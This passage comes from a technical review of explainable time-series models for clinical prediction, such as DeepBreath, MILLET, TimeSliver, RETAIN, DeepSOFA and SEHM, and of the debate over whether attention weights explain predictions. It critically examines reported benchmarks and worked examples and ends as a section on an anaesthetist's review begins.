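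| Group to detect | DeepBreath, training countries | Age and breathing rate, training countries | DeepBreath, new countries | Age and breathing rate, new countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No respiratory illness | 0.931 | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0.703 |
| Pneumonia | 0.749 | 0.637 | 0.739 | 0.315 |
| Wheezing disorder | 0.912 | 0.889 | 0.743 | 0.614 |
| Bronchiolitis | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.870 | 0.896 |

DeepBreath still performed well in the new countries, except on wheezing. For bronchiolitis, predictions from two numbers that any nurse can record were slightly better than the network's.

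To examine the explanations, doctors in Geneva marked when each child breathed in and out. In children without respiratory illness, the model that separates healthy from sick gave both phases similar attention. In most of the diseases, it gave more attention to breathing out, when abnormal sounds are more common. Heitmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the network responds to breathing rather than background noise, which was a concern because a network in their experiments could learn to recognize where a recording came from. But the comparison supports plausibility more than faithfulness. It also covers only the weights gᵢ, and an exhalation with a high weight would still have counted towards health if its pᵢ was low.

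### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows which seconds of a child's recording contain signs of disease, so we cannot use lung sounds to check whether segment scores identify the right segments. Early and colleagues built an artificial dataset, WebTraffic, in which the right segments are known. Each of its 1,000 series imitates a week of visits to a website, with 1,008 values at ten-minute intervals. One class is normal, and series in the other nine contain a distortion such as added noise, a cutoff or a peak. The distortion usually occupies a random window of between six hours and two days, though in one class it consists of isolated spikes.

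The MILLET study tested the pooling methods on three convolutional encoders. Averaged over the encoders, accuracy rose from 0.850 with average pooling to 0.874 with MILLET. The best combination, conjunctive pooling on the InceptionTime encoder, reached 0.940.

The explanations were judged by two scores. AOPCR measures how far the prediction falls as the top-ranked time steps are removed. NDCG@n, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the ranking puts the steps that were actually distorted at the top.

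| Method | AOPCR, average | NDCG@n, average | NDCG@n, InceptionTime only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILLET | 17.5 | 0.612 | 0.704 |
| Class activation mapping | 15.4 | 0.607 | 0.707 |
| SHAP | −0.7 | 0.266 | 0.259 |

CAM scored higher in one case, on NDCG@n with InceptionTime. Early and colleagues suspect this is because MILLET's explanations are sparse. For the cutoff class, MILLET marked mainly the beginning and end of the flat stretch and missed the time steps in between. A doctor might need only the start and end of a spell of low pressure, but missing the steps in between lowers the score.

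MILLET's lead elsewhere is also small on NDCG@n, and its figures are for the best of four pooling methods, while CAM had only one version. The formulas differ little when the classifier is linear, so one would expect a near tie.

Early and colleagues gave SHAP 500 samples to score 1,008 separate time steps, and they left out the versions of SHAP that group steps together because they wanted a score for every step. SHAP's poor result therefore shows little about how it would perform on 16 half-hour segments. Even so, MILLET was over 800 times faster than SHAP.

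Convolutional encoders usually pad the ends of a series with zeros, and this padding drew the models' attention to the beginning and end of the recording. Repeating the first and last values instead reduced the effect. This artefact would be easy to mistake for a finding in hospital data, because the first hours after admission often do matter.

On the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of single-variable series that includes some ECGs, conjunctive pooling raised average accuracy from 0.841 to 0.846. This gain is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.009, which suggests only that built-in scores do not reduce accuracy. AOPCR was 6.00 for MILLET and 5.71 for networks with average pooling. Attention pooling did badly on this score because its weights are the same for every class. Average pooling still did better when the model was an ensemble of ResNets, one of the three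 encoders.

### Keeping only the strongest evidence

An average over a long recording can obscure a short event. Suppose a patient's pressure falls for eight minutes of an eight-hour recording. Each of those minutes has an evidence score of 3.0, and the other 472 minutes score 0. The average over all the minutes is 0.05, while the average over the highest-scoring tenth is 0.5.

*SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) builds this selection into conjunctive pooling and gives each class its own attention weights. Because the largest values for a class are mostly positive, the selection tends to drop evidence against that class. If the model in the worked example kept only the top two of its four contributions, the reassuring half hour from 06:00 would not affect the score. SEA-Net would still display that half hour's −0.10, since it shows every time step's evidence, including those left out of the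 prediction.

SEA-Net is designed mainly to fit on devices with little memory. Its encoder runs filters of three lengths (5, 11 and 23 steps) in parallel, with a separate set for each channel, and then mixes the channels through a narrow layer. The whole model has 41,324 parameters, while MILLET with InceptionTime has 423,707. Switching MILLET's pooling back to a plain average removes only 1,041 parameters, so its built-in explanations add almost nothing to its size.

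The table compares the two on WebTraffic. Rehman and Mondal retrained MILLET twice, once with their own shorter training and once with the original 1,500 passes through the data.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Net, average of three runs | Shorter | 0.931 | 0.765 |
| MILLET, retrained | Shorter | 0.888 | 0.681 |
| MILLET, retrained | 1,500 passes | 0.918 | 0.643 |
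| MILLET, published average of five runs | 1,500 passes | 0.924 | 0.674 |
| MILLET, published ensemble of five | 1,500 passes | 0.940 | 0.694 |

The figures for MILLET differ for two reasons. Early and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks to get the published 0.940, while single networks reached 0.924. Most of the remaining drop to 0.888 comes from the shorter training, which was little more than a quarter as long.

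With equal training, SEA-Net is ahead by 0.043 in accuracy. Its lead over the published average is 0.007, far less than the spread of 0.032 between its own runs. Its advantage in localisation is more convincing, because its NDCG@n of 0.765 beats every version of MILLET in the table. Part of that advantage comes from selecting the strongest evidence, which alone raised NDCG@n from 0.733 to 0.765 on the same encoder. Keeping a tenth of the time steps worked better than keeping a twentieth. Rehman and Mondal base their claims about explanations on NDCG@n because they found that longer training alone can raise AOPCR.

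WebTraffic is also the dataset used to design SEA-Net, and the results on other datasets are weaker. On the 85 UCR datasets, SEA-Net's average accuracy was 0.810, compared with 0.827 for the retrained MILLET and 0.845 in MILLET's published results. A wider version of SEA-Net reached 0.829 with about a third fewer parameters than MILLET, which suggests that the lower accuracy comes from SEA-Net's small size rather than its design. The model has not yet been run on a small device.

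### Sorting readings into bins

*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) makes predictions from segments without using attention weights. It slides a window along the recording one step at a time, so the segments overlap, and computes two descriptions of each segment.

The first description is a vector that a learned convolution computes from segment k, and it forms row k of a table Q. The second description divides the values of each variable into bins, and row k of a table Z holds the fraction of the segment's readings in each bin. For example, with two bins for the patient's pressure, below 65 and at least 65, the ten minutes from 05:35 give (0, 1), those from 05:45 give (0.5, 0.5), and those from 05:50 give (1, 0).

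The model then multiplies the two tables:

P = ZᵀQ, or entry by entry, Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ ZₖᵢQₖⱼ.

Each row of P belongs to one bin. The row for pressures below 65 adds up the learned vectors of all the segments, each weighted in proportion to the time the patient spent below 65 during that segment. The segment from 05:35 adds nothing to this row, whatever its vector contains. P is the same size for short and long recordings, but it does not preserve the order of the segments. When order matters, Pandey and colleagues add a position signal to the input of the convolution.

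A linear classifier scores a class by multiplying each entry Pᵢⱼ by a weight wᵢⱼ and adding up the results. Segment k therefore contributes exactly Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼZₖᵢQₖⱼ, and these signed contributions, plus any constant, add up to the score.

TimeSliver rescales these numbers before reporting them. For each entry of P, it separates the segments that raised the class score from those that lowered it. It divides each segment's amount by the largest amount in the same direction and multiplies the result by the size of wᵢⱼ. Summing over all entries gives every segment one positive and one negative score. The division is meant to stop segments with large but irrelevant values from dominating.

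The division also means that the scores no longer match the segments' contributions to the prediction. Suppose two entries each have a weight of 1, and there are two segments, A and B. In the first entry A adds 1.0 and B adds 0.5, and in the second A adds 0.01 and B adds 0.02. A has contributed 1.01 in total and B 0.52. After each entry is divided by its largest value, A scores 1 + 0.5 and B scores 0.5 + 1, so the two tie at 1.5. The model allows an exact explanation, but the displayed scores are a rescaled version of it.

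Pandey and colleagues compared these scores with twelve other attribution methods. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to measure how well each method found the right time steps in four artificial datasets with known signals. For three real datasets, they kept only the time steps that a method ranked highest, set the rest to zero and trained new networks on the result. They then scored the method by the area under the curve of the networks' accuracy against the share of steps kept, from 0 to 100%.

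| Dataset | TimeSliver | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| FreqSum (artificial) | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| SeqComb-UV (artificial, one variable) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| SeqComb-MV (artificial, several variables) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| LowVar (artificial) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Sleep staging from EEG | 83.99 | 83.19 |
| Animal sounds | 74.30 | 73.24 |
| FordA (machine faults) | 93.87 | 93.65 |

The wide margins on artificial data nearly disappear on real data. On sleep recordings from 20 healthy people, Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method based on gradients, came second by 0.8, which is within the variation between runs. Retraining also measures whether the selected steps are informative for a new network, but the original network may not have used them. Most of the post-hoc methods explained an ordinary convolutional network, while TimeSliver explained its own predictions, so the scores depend on the choice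 of model as well as the quality of the explanation.

When Pandey and colleagues masked the 2% of time steps with the strongest negative scores in the sleep data, the score of the predicted stage rose by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.16 for Integrated Gradients, though both figures varied widely. On the other two datasets, the change was close to zero or slightly negative, perhaps because few recordings contained much evidence against the predicted class.

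TimeSliver predicts well for such a simple model. It averaged 75.6% accuracy on 26 datasets from the UEA archive, a collection of time series with several variables, while the next best methods averaged 74.3%. On the electrical signals from the body, it was about as accurate as the best competitor (66.9% versus 66.75%).

### Several variables at once

Some multiple instance models accept several variables without separating them in the explanation. *TimeMIL* (2024) pools segments in a way that accounts for their order, and it outperformed 26 other classifiers for multivariate series.

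LAXCAT (Hsieh, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Explainable Multivariate Time Series Classification*) uses two layers of attention, one for variables and one for time intervals. Each variable has its own convolution, which produces a vector for every interval. Within interval t, the model gives each variable i a weight αᵢₜ, with the weights adding up to one across variables, and uses these weights to combine the variables' vectors into one vector for the interval. It then gives each interval a weight βₜ and combines the interval vectors in the same way.

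The explanation is the product αᵢₜβₜ. If the half hour from 05:30 has a weight βₜ of 0.2, and within it pressure has a weight αᵢₜ of 0.7 and heart rate 0.3, their joint scores are 0.14 and 0.06. These scores are always positive and do not depend on the class. A further neural network makes the final prediction from the combined vector, so the scores generally cannot be converted into exact contributions to that prediction.

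Hsieh and colleagues tested LAXCAT on four-second EEG recordings. LAXCAT distinguished seizures from normal activity with an accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 72.2% for the best earlier attention model. The dataset has only 272 recordings, about 41 of them for testing, so the gap amounts to fewer than two recordings per test. In a second task, deciding which fist a person was moving, the accuracies were 87.2% and 84.1%. Intervals clearly helped in this task, since LAXCAT's accuracy fell to around 75% when it attended to single time points instead.

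The evidence that the weights fall in the right place is weaker. In an artificial dataset with a square wave hidden in one of three variables, LAXCAT placed 10.9% of its attention on the wave, compared with 7.9% for the best earlier model. For the fist movements, Hsieh and colleagues counted attention as correct if it fell on the electrodes nearest the motor cortex after the movement began. LAXCAT scored 24.2%, but that region seems to cover seven of the 15 electrodes for half of the recording, so evenly spread attention would score about 23%.

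AnchorMoE goes back to exact sums. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, cut the recording into patches that include all the variables. The model describes each patch by its shape, its frequencies and its similarity to the average patch. A router sends the patch to a few of several small networks, called experts, and each expert produces a score for every class. The model scales these scores by an estimate of how reliable they are, and a weight for each patch, πₚ, limits the influence of patches that look like background. If ℓₚ꜀ is the scaled score of patch p for class c, the prediction for that class is

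u꜀ = Σₚ πₚℓₚ꜀.

Every term is a signed contribution from one patch, and the terms add up exactly. But each term also depends on the rest of the recording. The weights πₚ add up to roughly one, so a larger weight on one patch leaves less for the others, and every score depends on a comparison with the average patch. Each contribution covers all the variables together, so unlike LAXCAT's weights, it does not separate pressure from heart rate.

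AnchorMoE had the best average accuracy rank on 18 UEA datasets, at 1.42, compared with 4.39 for the next best of the nine other classifiers. On four artificial datasets with known signals, it located the signal better than every post-hoc method tested. On the hardest of these datasets, its AUPRC was 0.584 and the best post-hoc method's was 0.353, so AnchorMoE still often highlighted the wrong patches.

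Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an exact sum doesn't guarantee that a model relies on meaningful signal. If the model relies on background noise, its contributions will accurately reflect that. On real data, they also retrained networks on the 20% of each recording that a method ranked highest. For the Heartbeat dataset, accuracy was 0.777 with the parts chosen by FIT, a post-hoc method, and 0.729 with those chosen by AnchorMoE's own contributions. On a separate measure of how well the importance ranking matched the model's behaviour, AnchorMoE scored 0.431 and FIT 0.347.

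## Whether attention weights explain the prediction

An attention weight sets only how much a vector counts in a sum. A clinician wants to know how much a stretch of the recording changed the predicted risk, which also depends on what the vector contains and what the network does with the sum. Developers of clinical models often present the weights as the explanation, and displaying them takes no extra computation because the model already produces them. RETAIN, an early clinical model, shows how weights differ from contributions to the prediction, because its developers worked out both exactly.

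### Weights and contributions in RETAIN

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from records of visits to doctors. Each visit is a list of zeros and ones, xⱼ, with a one for every type of diagnosis, drug or procedure recorded that day. The model turns these lists into a risk in four steps:

1. It multiplies each list by a table of learned numbers, E, to get a vector vⱼ = Exⱼ. Each recorded code k simply adds its own column, Eₖ, to the vector.
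2. A recurrent network reads the visits from the latest to the earliest and gives each visit an attention weight aⱼ. The weights are positive and add up to one.
3. A second recurrent network reads the visits in the same order and produces a list of variable weights βⱼ, one for each coordinate of vⱼ. These lie between −1 and 1.
4. The model adds up the weighted vectors and applies a linear classifier with weights w and constant b.

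The log-odds of heart failure are therefore

w · Σⱼ aⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) + b,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Standard attention models use a recurrent network to encode the inputs and a simpler network to compute the weights. RETAIN does the opposite, and its simple encoder allows the sum to be split into one term for each code in each visit:

contribution of code k in visit j = aⱼ · [w · (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)] · xⱼₖ.

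These terms and the constant add up exactly to the log-odds. Choi and colleagues write that the attention weight alone shows which visit was influential but not why. It may not even show which visit was. Suppose such a model treats each of the invented patient's half hours as a visit. The third column gives the bracketed part of the formula.

| Half hour from | Attention weight | Entry and its coefficient | Contribution |
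|---|---|---|---|
| 05:30 | 0.3 | Pressure below 65: 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 06:00 | 0.6 | Pressure below 65: 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 06:00 | 0.6 | Noradrenaline started: −1.4 | −0.84 |

The half hour from 06:00 has an attention weight of 0.6, twice that of the half hour from 05:30. But its two contributions to the log-odds nearly cancel, leaving an increase of 0.06, while the half hour from 05:30 raised the log-odds ten times as much. The formula also lets a doctor see the two opposing entries, which can't be seen from the weight alone.

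This design did not reduce accuracy. In a sample of 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without, RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of codes.

Choi and colleagues illustrated the formula with one patient, who had skin problems for some time, followed by an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The model predicted a risk of 24.7%, to which the recent heart codes contributed a lot and the skin codes almost nothing. When they fed the same visits to the model in reverse order, the risk dropped to 9.0%, a change in log-odds from −1.11 to −2.31. The codes and the table E were the same both times, so the whole difference came from the weights, which two recurrent networks had computed in a way nobody can readily follow. The formula shows exactly how the model used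 its weights, but not why the weights had those values.

Another experiment by Choi and colleagues shows that a code's contribution also depends on the other codes. When they added two heart drugs to the patient's record, the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, and the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat in the last visit shrank. The researchers suggest that proper medication can therefore help reduce the patient's risk. But the model learned from records, not from a trial, so the result shows only that adding the drugs to the record lowers the predicted risk.

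### The case against reading weights as importance

Most models that display attention weights have no such formula, so users have only the weights to rely on. Two 2019 studies of text classifiers argued that treating the weights as an explanation is a mistake. Their argument depends on three premises about how a measure of importance should behave.

One premise, consistency, is that attention weights should agree with other sound measures of importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. The weights were often uncorrelated with the gradients, although the gradients and the leave-one-out effects agreed well.

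The more controversial premise, exclusivity, holds that attention weights cannot explain a prediction if very different weights would have led to the same one. Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights in trained models, which often left the prediction almost unchanged. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within a small tolerance. Such weights were easy to find on many datasets.

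The remaining premise is that removing the highest-weighted items should change the decision quickly. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested this on models that sort questions by topic and reviews by rating. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and reran only the part of the network after the attention step. This test is lenient because it checks only whether the weights reflect the importance of the encoded vectors, whatever those vectors contain.

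Serrano and Smith found that in models with attention over sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. They then removed items one after another, from the highest weight down, until the class changed. Ranking the items by gradient instead often required fewer removals, and did so for more than half of the texts in ten of the 16 models with encoders. Ranking them by weight multiplied by gradient often required slightly fewer still.

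### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the consistency results but object to the argument from exclusivity. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. A text of 179 words has 179 weights and only one prediction to preserve, so it is unsurprising that many combinations preserve it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can explain a prediction even if other explanations exist.

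They proposed four tests and ran them on several datasets, including two from hospital discharge summaries in MIMIC-III. The task in one of these two was to detect a diagnosis of diabetes, and in the other to tell chronic from acute anaemia. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
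|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent network with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Separate-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Separate-word network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Separate-word network, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Separate-word network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

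Replacing the learned attention weights with equal weights tests whether attention improves a model's predictions. Attention made almost no difference on two sets of news articles, and Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those datasets because weights that a model does not need cannot explain its predictions. Attention did help on both hospital tasks.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied considerably for patients without diabetes. They conclude that the extreme alternatives found by Jain and Wallace are less remarkable than they seemed. This variation is still a problem for a hospital, because retraining the model could move the shading on a patient's chart without changing the model's accuracy.

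The separate-word network tests whether the attention weights carry information that another model can use. It processes each word without its neighbours and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. Weights from the recurrent model worked better than those the network learned itself, which is good evidence that attention had picked out useful words.

The last test trains a whole adversarial model to match the original predictions while moving its weights as far from the originals as possible. For each text it minimises

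difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights,

where λ sets how strongly the training favours different weights. On diabetes, one adversary kept an F1 of 0.775 and changed the predicted probabilities by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Its weights differed from the originals by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. Very different weights can therefore come from a properly trained model, though they were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace.

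Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the adversaries' weights are nevertheless inferior, because they guide the separate-word network badly. The diabetes result is weak evidence for this, because that adversary had a higher λ than the one just described and its own F1 had already dropped to 0.690. The film review data are stronger evidence. With the same λ, the adversary still had an F1 of 0.905, but its weights lowered the separate-word network's F1 from 0.905 to 0.700. On anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to the two sets being more similar.

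Both sides accept that alternative weights exist, but they disagree about what an explanation needs. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to show what was responsible for a prediction, and the results are evidence against that. Wiegreffe and Pinter show a weaker property, that trained weights contain real information about which words are useful.

### From text to clinical sequences

Detecting diabetes in a discharge summary is more like finding a phrase than predicting deterioration. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated Jain and Wallace's tests on clinical prediction tasks, but it also used text. Whether the results also hold for heart rates and blood pressures depends on how each experiment works.

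The exclusivity test would probably exaggerate the problem in minute-by-minute data. If one model put all its weight on the invented patient's reading at 03:10 and another put it all on 03:11, the standard measure of difference would give its maximum of 0.69 because the weights do not overlap, but a doctor would see practically the same chart. The test is more meaningful with half-hour segments, because moving the weight from the 03:00 segment to the 05:00 segment would change what the doctor looks at.

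Recurrent encoders cause the same difficulty for attention weights. A recurrent network can copy information about a fall in blood pressure into the vectors of all later segments. If three vectors each carry evidence of 1.0 for circulatory failure, any weights that add up to one give a total of 1.0, so the model could put its weight on any of the three without changing the prediction.

How easily attention weights can change also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The training failed to produce different weights for either task. Clinical risk prediction assigns one yes-or-no label to a long input, so it is more like the classification tasks where the training succeeded.

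*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) studies tasks in which the label depends on one small, unknown segment of the input, as a diagnosis may depend on one brief arrhythmia. It shows that a model can be accurate while its attention fails to identify the right segment, and that ordinary training does produce such models. Training methods that concentrate the attention weights on fewer segments reduced this problem.

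Clinical papers still often treat attention weights as importance scores. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, criticise this habit with the example of an anaesthetist who takes a high weight on a moment of EEG as the cause of the predicted depth of anaesthesia. They later credit attention with real interpretability because one model gave more weight to slow brain waves when it predicted deep anaesthesia. This agreement with known physiology makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful.

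### DeepSOFA's hourly maps

*DeepSOFA* (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2019) predicts death in hospital at every hour of an intensive care stay. It uses the 14 variables behind SOFA, a standard severity score for organ failure. The model was trained on data from Boston and tested on 36,216 stays in Florida, where its mean AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 and 0.85 for two methods that predict from the SOFA score itself.

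A recurrent network converts the data into a vector for each hour. At every new hour, an attention layer distributes weights over the hours so far. These weights form a triangular map with one column for each prediction and darker squares for higher weights. Shickel and colleagues say the maps let clinicians see exactly which hours matter most and understand why the network makes its predictions.

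Shickel and colleagues give the example of a patient who survived. The attention weights settled on the fifth hour after admission and stayed there for the remaining seven hours. In the raw data for that hour, creatinine had fallen, while urine output and the level of consciousness had risen. They conclude that these changes contributed to the prediction of survival.

The attention map does not fully support this reading. Because the network is recurrent, the vector for the fifth hour also contains information from the first four, so the important event may have come earlier. The map does not separate variables, and people chose the three changes after looking at the chart. It also does not show whether an hour raised or lowered the predicted risk. If creatinine had risen instead, a dark square in the same place would have seemed to explain a prediction of death equally well. The timing is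 uncertain too, because the model carries each laboratory value forward until the next result. A drop in creatinine therefore marks the time of a blood test, not necessarily the time the kidneys improved.

The attention map may still be right about this patient. One could test this by replacing the fifth hour's data with the patient's earlier values and checking whether the predicted risk rises more than when other hours are replaced. Retraining from several random starting points would show whether the same hour gets the most weight each time. The accuracy of the predictions does not depend on whether the map is right, and a doctor could use the risk curve without it.

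### Two conditions for an exact explanation

Both problems with DeepSOFA's map and the success of RETAIN's formula follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose a network forms a weighted sum of segment vectors and converts it into log-odds s:

s = g(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ).

If g is linear, so that g(h) = w · h + b, then

s = b + a₁(w · h₁) + a₂(w · h₂) + … + aₙ(w · hₙ),

and every vector has an exact share. A nonlinear g generally has no such split. For example, let g be max(0, total − 1), which ignores evidence until it exceeds 1. Two segments that supply 0.6 each give a score of 0.2, although either one alone gives 0. Equal shares of 0.1 would add up, but they come from a convention for dividing the credit and not from the model's own calculation.

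A vector's exact share of the score is also its segment's exact share only if the vector depends on nothing outside that segment. Suppose a fall in pressure gives the first half hour a value of 2, and the next half hour, which is quiet, has a value of 0. If a recurrent encoder adds half of the previous value to each, the encoded values are 2 and 1. With attention weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The explanation would assign 82% of the score to the quiet half hour, even though all of it came from the fall.

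A segment-level explanation is exact when each weighted vector depends only on its own segment and everything after the weighting is linear. RETAIN meets both conditions. Its encoder is also linear, so its formula applies to single codes as well as whole visits. The explanation is exact only when the attention weights are treated as fixed, because they can depend on the whole recording.

Serrano and Smith's experiments provide evidence for the condition on vectors. They trained the same classifiers with a recurrent encoder, with a convolution that covers two neighbouring words on each side, and with no encoder. The recurrent models' decisions often did not change until most of the attention weights had been removed. Decisions changed much sooner with the convolution, and sooner still without an encoder. Attention weights there ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. However,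 removing the encoder lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 72.3% on topics and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon reviews. RETAIN avoided such a loss by using recurrent networks to compute its weights.

Some later models use RETAIN's formula without meeting its conditions. *Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) predicts death in intensive care and the progression of kidney disease. Its model computes weights for time steps and variables much as RETAIN does, but it also passes the data through Transformer layers, which mix information from all time steps, and through a nonlinear network after pooling. Each input's score is the product of its value, its learned encoding and the two kinds of weight, so it does not account for the Transformer layers or the nonlinear network. The score also omits the output weights w, so its sign does not show whether an input raised or lowered the risk.

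Li and Padman report that deleting highly scored inputs affects the predictions. This supports the ranking of inputs by score, but it does not show that a score measures how much an input contributed to the prediction. On MIMIC-IV, their model had a slightly higher AUROC than RETAIN (0.950 compared with 0.944) and a much higher F1 (0.865 compared with 0.667).

### The Self-Explaining Hierarchical Model

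Li and colleagues designed their surgical model, the Self-Explaining Hierarchical Model (SEHM), to trace predictions back to the raw measurements. They call this end-to-end interpretability and argue that earlier attention models lack it.

The first part applies attention within fixed blocks, so each minute in a 30-minute block can interact only with the other 29. The attention layer multiplies its weights directly by the raw readings, with gaps coded as zeros. Each block vector is therefore a weighted sum of measurements from that block, and SEHM meets the condition on vectors that DeepSOFA fails. In one comparison for delirium, keeping attention within blocks instead of applying it over the whole operation also raised the AUROC from 0.734 to 0.757 and halved the time needed for a batch of predictions.

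Next, a recurrent layer processes the block vectors in order and computes the prediction. It can learn how a patient's health changes over hours, but it is nonlinear, so the second condition does not hold.

The third part is a separate network that runs alongside the recurrent layer and supplies the explanation. Let z be the list of all numbers in the block vectors and f(z) the probability from the recurrent layer. The extra network computes a coefficient θᵢ for each number and approximates the prediction by

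g(z) = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₘzₘ.

Multiplying these coefficients by the attention weights gives a signed contribution for every reading. To train the network, Li and colleagues take random points close to z and minimise

‖θ(z) − ∇f(z)‖ + λ × (a limit on how fast θ can change),

where ∇f(z) is the gradient of the recurrent layer's output. The coefficients thus learn to match the gradient, and the added penalty keeps explanations similar for similar patients.

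### How well SEHM predicts

Li and colleagues compared SEHM with 13 other neural networks at predicting three surgical complications. They also tested it at predicting circulatory failure in HiRID, using eight hours of data ending eight hours before the failure began. SEHM has two versions with different recurrent layers, and the table shows the better version's result on each measure.

| Outcome | Share of positive cases | AUROC, SEHM | AUROC, best other | AUPRC, SEHM | AUPRC, best other |
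|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 52.6% | 0.757 | 0.744 | 0.780 | 0.768 |
| Pneumonia | 2.2% | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.151 | 0.141 |
| Acute kidney injury | 6.1% | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| Circulatory failure (HiRID) | 6.8% | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.565 | 0.535 |

SEHM performed best on every task, by margins larger than the variation between its ten training runs. The strongest comparison model on most tasks was BRITS, a recurrent network that fills in missing values as it processes the data. Only 12,904 of the 111,888 operations had delirium labels.

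The comparison includes no boosted decision trees, although trees given only current values beat every network in the original HiRID benchmark. Li and colleagues describe splitting the data by sample, and one HiRID stay can supply many eight-hour samples. If parts of the same stay ended up in both the training and test data, the HiRID figures would be too high for all the models. The AUPRC of 0.565 is not comparable with the values of about 0.39 in the original benchmark, which used different samples and a different prediction window.

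Li and colleagues tried blocks of 10 to 60 minutes for the three complications and found that block size had a moderate effect. Thirty minutes was usually best, though one version predicted delirium best with 10-minute blocks. SEHM beat the other models at every block size. Longer blocks speed up training because the recurrent layer has fewer steps to process, but the gain levels off at around 60 minutes.

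### How well SEHM explains

Li and colleagues evaluated the explanations with three measures. Local accuracy is the mean squared error between the sum of the contributions and the predicted probability. The removal score measures how much the prediction changes as the 2,000 highest-ranked data points are removed, averaged over the removal. Stability compares the change in the explanation with a small change in the input, and lower values are better.

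SEHM was compared with several post-hoc methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one patient. KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP both estimate SHAP values. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the patient's data with a baseline input, such as all zeros. The comparison also included RAIM, an attention model for patient monitoring that uses its own weights as the explanation.

| Method | Local accuracy (lower is better) | Removal score (higher is better) | Stability (lower is better) |
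|---|---|---|---|
| SEHM | 0.233 | 0.558 | 3.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.265 | 0.332 | 9.0 |
| LIME | 0.296 | 0.193 | 12.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.318 | 0.275 | 5.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.324 | 0.114 | 10.2 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.384 | 0.112 | 8.7 |
| RAIM | – | 0.151 | 5.3 |

SEHM has the best value in every column, but its local accuracy is poor in absolute terms. The predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1, so guessing 0.5 for every prediction would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25, and would reach 0.25 only if every prediction were exactly 0 or 1. SEHM's error of 0.233 is barely below this limit. The square root of 0.233 is 0.48, so a typical error is about 48 percentage points. A doctor who added up the contributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 30% could easily get a total of 78%.

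The training objective may be part of the reason, because it trains the linear network to match the slope of f but has no term for matching its value. If a prediction depends on a single number z through the logistic curve, then at z = 2 the probability is 0.88 and the slope is 0.105. A network that matches the slope exactly outputs 0.105 × 2 = 0.21, which is 0.67 too low. The approximation also has no constant term, so it gives 0 when z is 0, while the logistic curve gives 0.5.

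The other methods may have poor values because their scores are not designed to add up to the patient's prediction. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the prediction for a baseline input, and SHAP values add up to the difference from an average prediction. Unless one adds the baseline or average prediction back, the sum will miss the patient's prediction by that amount, however good the scores are. A baseline prediction of 0.56 would be enough to produce the error of 0.318 for Integrated Gradients. The column is therefore weak evidence that SEHM explains predictions better than these methods do.

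The removal scores support SEHM more strongly. They depend only on how the data points rank, and a ranking can be useful even if the sizes of the contributions are wrong. SEHM's score is much better than DeepLIFT's, the next best. RAIM's score is harder to compare because RAIM's weights explain its own predictions, not SEHM's.

Stability is a less independent test because SEHM's training penalises coefficients that change quickly, while the post-hoc methods have no such penalty. A method could also easily get a perfect stability score without being informative, by highlighting the same minutes for every patient.

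### Two operations reviewed by an anaesthetist

One anaesthetist reviewed explanations from SEHM, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP for two operations. The charts covered the last 100 minutes and showed three of the 56 variables: heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure.

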